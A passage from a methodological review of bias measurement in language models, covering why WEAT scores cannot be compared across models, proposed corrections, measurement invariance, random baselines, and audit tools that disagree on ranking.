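| ToxiGen | −0.19 (n.s.), −0.43 | −0.62, −0.50 | −0.31, −0.25 |

All 18 correlations are negative and 15 are significant (n.s. marks the other three). Gemma's correlations are all weak. Jeliński and colleagues think its smaller size is the most likely reason, but they didn't test this. They attribute Mistral's weak result on ToxiGen to a ceiling effect, because the more harmful versions were all about equally toxic.

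The statistical significance is probably overstated. The 63 data points on ToxiGen (seven versions times nine groups) all come from two fine-tuned copies of one model. The blended versions lie on a straight line between those copies, so anything that changes steadily along the line will correlate with the benchmark.

The team's comparison with other methods suggests how much this matters. Their baseline was a version of SEAT, the sentence-level WEAT, that uses the plain difference between mean cosines, so it is closer to a change in s than to a change in d. They also tried CKA drift, which measures how much a model's representations have changed but not in which direction. The table shows the results for Llama. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random case of increased bias above a random case with no increase, and guessing gives 0.5.

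| Method | WildGuardMix: correlation | WildGuardMix: detection | DecodingTrust: correlation | DecodingTrust: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | −0.68 | 0.96 | −0.84 | 0.95 |
| SEAT | −0.45 | 0.78 | −0.45 | 0.75 |
| CKA drift | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Relative representations clearly beat SEAT on both benchmarks, and the order was the same for Mistral and Gemma. On ToxiGen, neither method was consistently better across the three models. On WildGuardMix, Llama's correlation with CKA drift was almost the same size as its correlation with ΔB, so knowing how far the model had moved was nearly as informative as knowing which way each group had moved. On DecodingTrust, the direction clearly added information.

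Rewording the sentences changed the results little. Across six versions of the attribute sentences, detection for Llama on WildGuardMix stayed between 0.82 and 0.90, and rewording the target sentences had even less effect. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds changed ΔB by only about 0.003. The method takes about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the benchmarks.

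### Why ΔB does not rank unrelated models

ΔB has no natural zero or unit. In the repeated runs on Llama, harmless fine-tuning moved the groups by an average of 0.291 towards the positive sentences, while the harmful mixture moved them by 0.051 towards the negative ones. The order is right, but we can't conclude from the sizes that the first model improved six times as much as the second got worse. Jeliński and colleagues also stress that a small shift doesn't mean either model is unbiased. If the base model is heavily biased and fine-tuning leaves it that way, ΔB is zero.

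They suggest that the two models can be trained independently, but all their experiments compare a fine-tuned model with its own base. The geometry also gives reason to doubt the suggestion. B depends only on differences between cosines, so in the idealised calculation anisotropy shrinks it exactly as it shrinks s. The same content would give a B about 26 times larger in BERT's layer 11 than in XLNet's.

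B doesn't have a fixed range either. It can't exceed the average distance between the positive and negative sentences, and that distance depends on the model. These differences are likely to be much smaller between a model and its fine-tuned copy, although fine-tuning can change the geometry too.

The method also measures attitudes rather than the gender stereotypes in the three WEAT tests. A negative ΔB for women means that sentences about women have moved closer to sentences about shame, pain or oppression. That could reflect hostility or more text about discrimination against women. ΔB can't show whether mathematics has moved closer to men. Researchers could replace the positive and negative sentences with sentences about careers and families, but they would then have to check the new score against a model's outputs again.

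BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet were each trained from scratch, so they have no common base model from which to measure a shift.

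## What the cases share and what a valid comparison would have to report

WEAT scores cannot be compared across models for four separate reasons, and each proposed correction deals with only some of them. Anyone ranking two models therefore has to report, in addition to d, at least the raw scores behind it, a description of each model's geometry, and an estimate of the scores each model would give by chance.

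### Which correction addresses which failure

The range of s differs between models because its maximum possible value differs and because anisotropy shrinks it. By the earlier estimate, anisotropy shrinks it about 26 times more in XLNet's layer 11 than in BERT's.

The effect size d has a fixed range, but its meaning varies. In DistilBERT, s separated one selection of job titles more clearly than the other, but d was lower for that selection.

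Models also differ in which words count as similar. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate determines nearly all of the variation in cosine similarity. GPT-2's maths/arts score went from −0.58 to 0.69 when Ono and colleagues whitened its vectors.

The extraction procedure matters as well. Published career/family scores for BERT alone run from 0.21 to 1.47.

A different range or spread changes the size of a score but not its sign. Dominant coordinates and extraction choices can also change the sign, so even the weaker claim that two models lean in the same direction may be wrong.

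| Correction | Range of s | Meaning of d | Which words count as similar | Extraction procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size d | Fixes it | Creates the problem | No effect | No effect |
| SAME | Removes the ceiling, but only part of the shrinkage from anisotropy | Avoids it, because SAME doesn't divide by the spread | No effect | No effect |
| Whitening | Probably reduces the differences | No effect | Weakens dominant directions, but can enlarge noise | No effect |
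| Deleting dominant directions | Probably reduces the differences | No effect | Helps, but depends on how many directions are deleted | No effect |
| Relative representations | Useful for versions of one model | Avoids it | Not tested | No effect |
| Averaging over many sentences | No effect | Removes some noise from the spread | No effect | Makes the vectors more stable |

The last column is nearly empty because no formula can choose a layer or a set of sentences, so researchers can only state their choice and try others. They can also combine corrections, for example by computing SAME on whitened vectors. This would weaken the dominant directions and avoid dividing by the spread, but whitening could still hide a real difference in how strongly two models separate the genders.

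### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups. The usual way to check it starts from a simple model of each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the test is meant to measure, such as depression. The loading is how much the answer to a question changes when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. If a depression questionnaire asks about tiredness, night-shift workers might score a point higher on that question than equally depressed office workers, which is a difference in intercept. Or their answers might rise only half as much as office workers' answers for the same increase in depression, which is a difference in loading.

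*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the trait in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one unit of the trait means the same in every group. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need to compare group averages. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, groups' scores can't be compared at all without configural invariance.

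In WEAT, a word's s corresponds to the answer, and the word's association with gender corresponds to the trait. Anisotropy changes the loading. The intercept changes if, for example, *he* has a higher value than *she* in a dominant coordinate that all the target words share, because every s then rises by the same amount. This shift cancels in d, which subtracts one target group's mean s from the other's, but it can change the sign of a single word's s. Configural invariance fails if s mainly reflects something other than gender, such as a word's position in the sentence.

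Different claims about models require different levels of invariance. Saying that two models lean in the same direction requires the score to measure gender in both, with a positive loading in each. Ranking models by the gap in mean s also requires equal loadings, and comparing the s of individual words requires equal intercepts as well.

These conditions are hard to test formally because the standard method needs many respondents in each group, and a pretrained model gives only one s per word. The closest thing to a sample of respondents is the 330 BERT copies that Schröder and colleagues retrained with known gender proportions. Comparing BERT's loading with XLNet's would require a similar set of XLNet copies.

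*Position* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, argues that researchers must test for invariance before treating a model's scores as equivalent to a person's. If the test works differently in people and models, either the test is flawed or the trait differs. *GYROval* (2026) summarises an example from a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. In people, agreement with statements describing a trait correlated negatively with agreement with statements describing its opposite (−0.69 to −0.82). In the models, the correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81), because the models tended to agree with both or disagree with both.

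Ono and colleagues present whitening as a way to achieve one aspect of measurement invariance. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment software, also warns that raw cosines differ in size between model families for reasons unrelated to bias.

Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* notes that cross-cultural researchers dispute the requirement, and that the human survey it builds on does not meet the scalar condition across populations. The objection is reasonable when departures from invariance are small. If two models' loadings differ by at most 20%, a gap three times as large in one of them still supports a ranking, but a possible 26-fold difference in loading is too large to ignore.

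### Effect sizes in a 2026 recruitment study

Researchers still report WEAT scores for several models side by side. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a September 2026 study of agentic and communal job postings, does this for a Gemma and a Qwen embedding model. It applies the test separately to job titles and full descriptions, using the eight male and eight female terms from the original WEAT. The Gemma model scored 1.42 on titles and 1.01 on descriptions, while the Qwen model scored 1.45 on titles and between 1.01 and 1.45 on descriptions.

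The study's main WEAT claim is that agentic postings are more closely associated with male terms than communal postings are. That claim depends only on the sign of d and its p-value, and all four results are positive and significant. It supports the study's main experiment, whose findings don't depend on the size of d either. In that experiment, six chat models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. Female candidates averaged 6.72 out of 10 for agentic jobs and 7.53 for communal ones, while the difference for male candidates was not significant.

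The description of the effects as "large" does depend on the size of the scores. With 40 postings, random splits give d a standard deviation of about 0.32, so all four scores are well above what chance would produce. But the scores don't measure how far apart the postings are in cosine similarity. Qwen's 1.45 against Gemma's 1.42 also doesn't show that Qwen is more stereotyped, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. The p-values can't separate the two models on titles, because both are 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 2,000 random splits.

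The size of d also didn't match the chat models' behaviour. Gemma's d was higher for titles than for descriptions. Yet with only the titles as input, the type of posting made no significant difference to the chat models' ratings for women. With only the descriptions, their ratings for women were 0.69 points lower for agentic jobs. The two results can both be true because the chat models and the embedding models are different systems, and the researchers call the WEAT results indirect evidence. But an auditor who compared effect sizes to find the most harmful text would have picked the titles.

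The paper states that communal postings lie closer to the female terms than to the male ones "by construction". A positive d doesn't guarantee this, because both groups of postings could lean male, with the agentic ones leaning further. Checking the claim requires the s of each posting, which the paper plots.

To allow for differences in scale between the chat models, the researchers subtracted each model's average rating before combining the results. This equalises the intercepts but not the loadings. The gap for women stayed at 0.82 points, but its standardised effect size rose from 0.309 to 0.448 because the ratings now varied less between models. The same gap can therefore have very different effect sizes, even in a test that uses no word vectors.

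### A procedure for comparing two models

Some of the following steps are published recommendations. The others are inferences from the experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and the other models.

1. State the kind of claim, which could be a shared direction, equal significance, a ranking or a ratio. This step is an inference from the different assumptions behind each claim. None of the later steps is enough to justify a ratio such as "twice as biased".
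2. Fix the word lists, the layer, the context sentences and the pooling method (how word pieces and sentences are combined into one vector) before computing any scores. This is an inference from the wide range of published scores for BERT. Otherwise, a researcher could try several procedures and report only the one that gave a significant result.
3. Report each target word's s, the gap between the groups, the spread within each group, the length of the normalised attribute difference, the anisotropy, d and p. State the formula for d and the ceiling that follows from it. Ono and colleagues recommend checking anisotropy before any test based on cosines, and Schröder and colleagues recommend reporting p with d. The other items are inferences.
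4. Compute a random baseline from matched word pairs. This is an inference from the way geometry changes the scale of s, although earlier work contains a similar idea.
5. Repeat the test with other reasonable layers, sentences and word lists, and give intervals. This has a basis in several published experiments.
6. Report corrected and uncorrected scores together, as Ono and colleagues recommend. They want auditors to be able to see both, because a correction can hide a documented bias as well as reveal a new one.

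The repetitions in step 5 should also vary the gender words. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) scored 320 professions with ten different gender pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *her* and *his*. For each of four bias measures, it then calculated how well the pairs agreed on whether each profession leaned male or female. The direction for *professor*, for example, depended on the pair. Agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 across the four measures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

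Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, show how to include such variation in the analysis. They measured how strongly seven BERT-type models associate personality words with men and women, using the models' predictions for blanked-out words. Their statistical model treats the sentence templates and the personality words as random samples:

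association = effect of gender + effect of template + effect of word + error

This separates the effect of gender from the quirks of individual sentences. The team also resampled the data 1,000 times to get intervals for the effect sizes. A WEAT study could do the same by resampling its target words, gender pairs and context sentences. With only eight words per group, we expect the intervals to be wide.

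### How to compute a random baseline

A random baseline estimates how large the gap is when the attribute words have nothing to do with gender. For the maths/arts test, we replace the eight male–female pairs with eight other pairs, such as *north* and *south*, and compute the gap in mean *s* between the maths and arts words. We repeat this with many other sets of eight pairs. Since neither *north* nor *south* is the male word, a coin toss decides which word in each pair replaces the male one, so the gaps average about zero. Their standard deviation is the baseline spread.

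WEAT's p-value doesn't provide this information, because the permutation test reshuffles the target words, whereas the baseline replaces the gender words. Suppose a model separates maths words from arts words so sharply that almost any pair of words lies closer to one group or the other. The permutation test could then give a tiny p-value for *north* and *south* as well as for *he* and *she*. The baseline would show that the gender pairs are not unusual.

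The replacement words should resemble the gender words in everything except gender. They should be about as common as the gender words and have the same number of word pieces, because dominant coordinates can depend on both word frequency and token position. The two words in a pair should also be about as similar to each other as *he* and *she* are. A pair such as *table* and *justice* would produce a longer attribute difference and therefore a wider baseline.

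Gender pairs also tend to differ somewhat in a shared direction. Unrelated pairs don't, so the differences within them cancel more when averaged. The baseline would then be too narrow and make the gender gap look more exceptional than it is. Reporting the lengths of both the real and the replacement attribute differences would reveal this. A researcher could also compare single gender pairs with single replacement pairs.

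*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) used an earlier version of the idea to look for associations between first names and other words in static vectors. It compared each association with those found after 10,000 random rotations. Each rotation turned all the word vectors together but left the name vectors in place, so any match between names and words after a rotation was accidental.

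Random rotations treat all directions as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a model whose word vectors are concentrated in a few directions. A baseline built from real word pairs preserves this geometry.

### An invented comparison

Suppose two models give the following results on the maths/arts test:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean s | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| Baseline spread | 0.020 | 0.001 |
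| Gap divided by baseline spread | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The gap is 0.060 in Model 1 and 0.004 in Model 2, so Model 1's is 15 times larger. But unrelated word pairs often produce gaps of 0.02 in Model 1 and about 0.001 in Model 2. Model 2 ranks higher once we divide by these baselines, because its gap is four times the usual size and Model 1's is three times.

Like d, this ratio cancels any uniform shrinkage, but it doesn't correct for a dominant coordinate that varies from word to word, which would distort both the gap and the baseline.

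The new ranking may not be reliable either. If each baseline came from only 20 sets of pairs, the estimated spread would have a standard error of about 16%, enough to make 3.0 and 4.0 hard to tell apart. Using 1,000 sets would reduce this to about 2%, but the choice of target words would still matter. If resampling those words gave intervals of 0.040 to 0.080 for the first gap and 0.003 to 0.005 for the second, the ratios would range from 2.0 to 4.0 and from 3.0 to 5.0. The difference between them would then be within the margin of error.

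Even a clear difference would show only that the association is easier to detect in Model 2, not that Model 2 is more harmful. A model with less noisy vectors would have a narrower baseline, so it could get a higher ratio with the same stereotype.

Harm depends on what people use the vectors for. In a program that ranks CVs by cosine, it also depends on how widely the other scores are spread. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* says of its own results that an association in the vectors doesn't prove that a search system ranks candidates unfairly, and it recommends testing the rankings directly.

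### Whether ranks avoid the problem

We could report the proportion of maths-arts word pairs in which the maths word has the higher s, instead of measuring the gap. This proportion runs from 0 to 1 in every model, and it stays the same if all the scores shrink by the same factor. It also corrects the result in the earlier example with eight job titles, where the perfectly separated groups had a lower d (1.31) than the overlapping groups (1.57). A male-stereotyped title outscores a female-stereotyped one in 100% of the pairs in the separated groups and in 94% of the pairs in the overlapping ones.

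However, every perfectly separated test gets the same score of 1, whether the gap is 0.004 or 0.4. Ranks also can't correct a dominant coordinate or an extraction choice that puts words in the wrong order.

### Ten audit tools that disagree on ranking

Tests of a model's outputs use its answers or predictions instead of the angles between vectors. Some also have natural units. If one model recommends women for 40% of engineering jobs and another for 48%, the percentages mean the same thing for both models.

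But output tests can have scale problems too, because a standardised result, like d, depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Shrestha and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of BERT's predictions. For professions that employ similar numbers of men and women, the scores differed by 0.41 between genders, and gender explained 13% of their variation. For a list of 104 gender-neutral nouns, the difference was almost the same, 0.40, but gender explained only 6% of the variation.

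More seriously, different output tests produce different rankings. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten audit tools on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The tools covered 40 occupations with 268 test items. Some used direct questions about stereotypes, and others used tasks in which the models had to describe people, write reference letters, identify whom a pronoun refers to, or choose between equally qualified candidates.

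Eight of the ten tools detected gender bias, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The other two had almost nothing to measure, because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The team compared the eight tools' rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the tools rank the models identically. W was 0.07 (p = 0.83) and needed to exceed 0.23 to be significant. The ranking covered nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates.

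To check whether the ten models were simply too similar to rank, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Several tools then ranked the models more consistently across different halves of their items. The consistency of one tool, based on descriptions of people, rose from 0.39 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. But the tools still didn't agree with one another, even on the six added models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68).

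The direction of the measured bias also varied with the tools' format. When the models wrote freely about people or interpreted ambiguous pronouns, they tended to follow male stereotypes. When they had to choose a candidate, they tended to favour women. Guey and colleagues therefore think the tools probably measure different things, rather than measuring one thing badly. This resembles a failure of configural invariance, but between tests instead of between groups.

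With nine models, the study can rule out strong agreement among the tools but not weak agreement. The team rebuilt all ten tools instead of running the original code, and one of the tools is their own. They repeated the experiment with social class and again found no agreement on ranking (W = 0.10). For age, the tools agreed somewhat (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the result was no longer significant when the team excluded tools that could barely distinguish the models.

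Individual tools would also need many more items to rank models this similar. For a consistency of 0.8, the team estimates that the tool based on descriptions of people would need about 248 items instead of 40, the team's own tool about 1,000 instead of 32, and the hiring test only 38 instead of 12. More items would make each tool's ranking more stable, but tools that measure different things could still rank the models differently.

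A company choosing between two models can still use an output test that closely matches the intended use, such as ranking real CVs for real jobs. Such a test can support a comparison for that use, but it can't establish which model is more biased in general.

### A noise floor for bias scores across languages

An output test also needs an estimate of how much its score changes when nothing important has changed. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, October 2026) measured this for bias scores in different languages by testing ten open models on 362 English items and their translations into seven other languages. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. The score is 0.5 if the two are equally likely under the model, and higher if the stereotyped one is more likely.

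To find the noise floor, Kumar reworded the English items without changing their meaning, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The average score typically moved by about 0.008, so a difference of that size between two languages could be due to wording or the selection of items.

The average score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language. The drop ranged from 0.007 in Spanish, which is within the noise floor, to 0.030 in Hindi. Only 28 of the 70 drops were statistically reliable. Kumar added artificial shifts of known size to check the test's sensitivity. The test detected 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02. Reliably detecting shifts of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language.

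WEAT researchers could use the same check by moving the maths words towards the male words in each model and measuring how large the shift has to be before the test detects it. If the shift has to be much larger in one model than in another, a non-significant score from that model is weaker evidence that the association is absent.

The size of the drops also depended on the scoring formula. Kumar normally averaged the log-probabilities over a continuation's tokens, but summing them increased the drop in Swahili from 0.029 to 0.099. Languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same sentence, so their scores are never in exactly the same units. Two models that split text into tokens differently have the same problem, even if both are tested in English.

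A real drop in the average still doesn't show that a model is less biased in another language. Kumar checked whether the models kept the same preferences on individual items. Scores for English items correlated at 0.48 with scores for their rewordings, but only at 0.23 with scores for their translations. The translated scores were generally about as far from 0.5 as the English ones, so the preferences hadn't disappeared. Many had changed direction, and they partly cancelled out in the average.
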